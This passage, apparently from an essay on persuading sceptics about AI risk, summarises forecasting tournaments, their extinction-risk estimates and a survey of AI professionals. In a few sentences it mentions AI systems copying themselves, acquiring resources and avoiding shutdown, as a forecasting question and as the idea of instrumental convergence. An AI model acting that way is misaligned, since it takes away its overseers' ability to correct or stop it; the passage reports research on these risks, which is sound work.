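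None of the eight was a dated scenario or a work of fiction. The closest was an essay by Ajeya Cotra that compares training an AI to a child choosing someone to run a company she has inherited. It came second to last, but this is very weak evidence against stories because the essay differed from the others in many ways. The study measured which material researchers liked, not whether it changed their minds, and it took place before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

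In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to find out what would change people's minds. Its tournament rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. After months of discussion, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still 0.38%, while the experts' was 3%.

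The institute followed this with a smaller project, published in March 2024, in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating and questioning each other. They estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, hardly changed their estimate. The concerned group changed its estimate by five percentage points, but its final figure was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The researchers found little support for the idea that the sceptics hadn't engaged with the arguments. The groups agreed about much of what would happen in the next few years, but differed more about how quickly the world can change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

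Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators such as METR would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one. Yet many of the sceptics apparently found a terrible outcome believable over a period longer than this century. When asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

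These studies predate the most capable AI systems, but in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early predictions and found that both groups had underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But participants who predicted the near future well were neither more nor less worried about the distant future than the others, so we can't use their early record to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

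Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals for a study published in 2025. Their opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can control and as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. The people least worried about catastrophe tended to know the least about such ideas. Reading about them might make people more worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about them, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

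No published study appears to compare how sceptics respond to a scenario and to a story about the same catastrophe. Green and Brock found that a fiction label made little difference, but their participants read stories on other subjects, and few of them would have had a professional opinion to defend.
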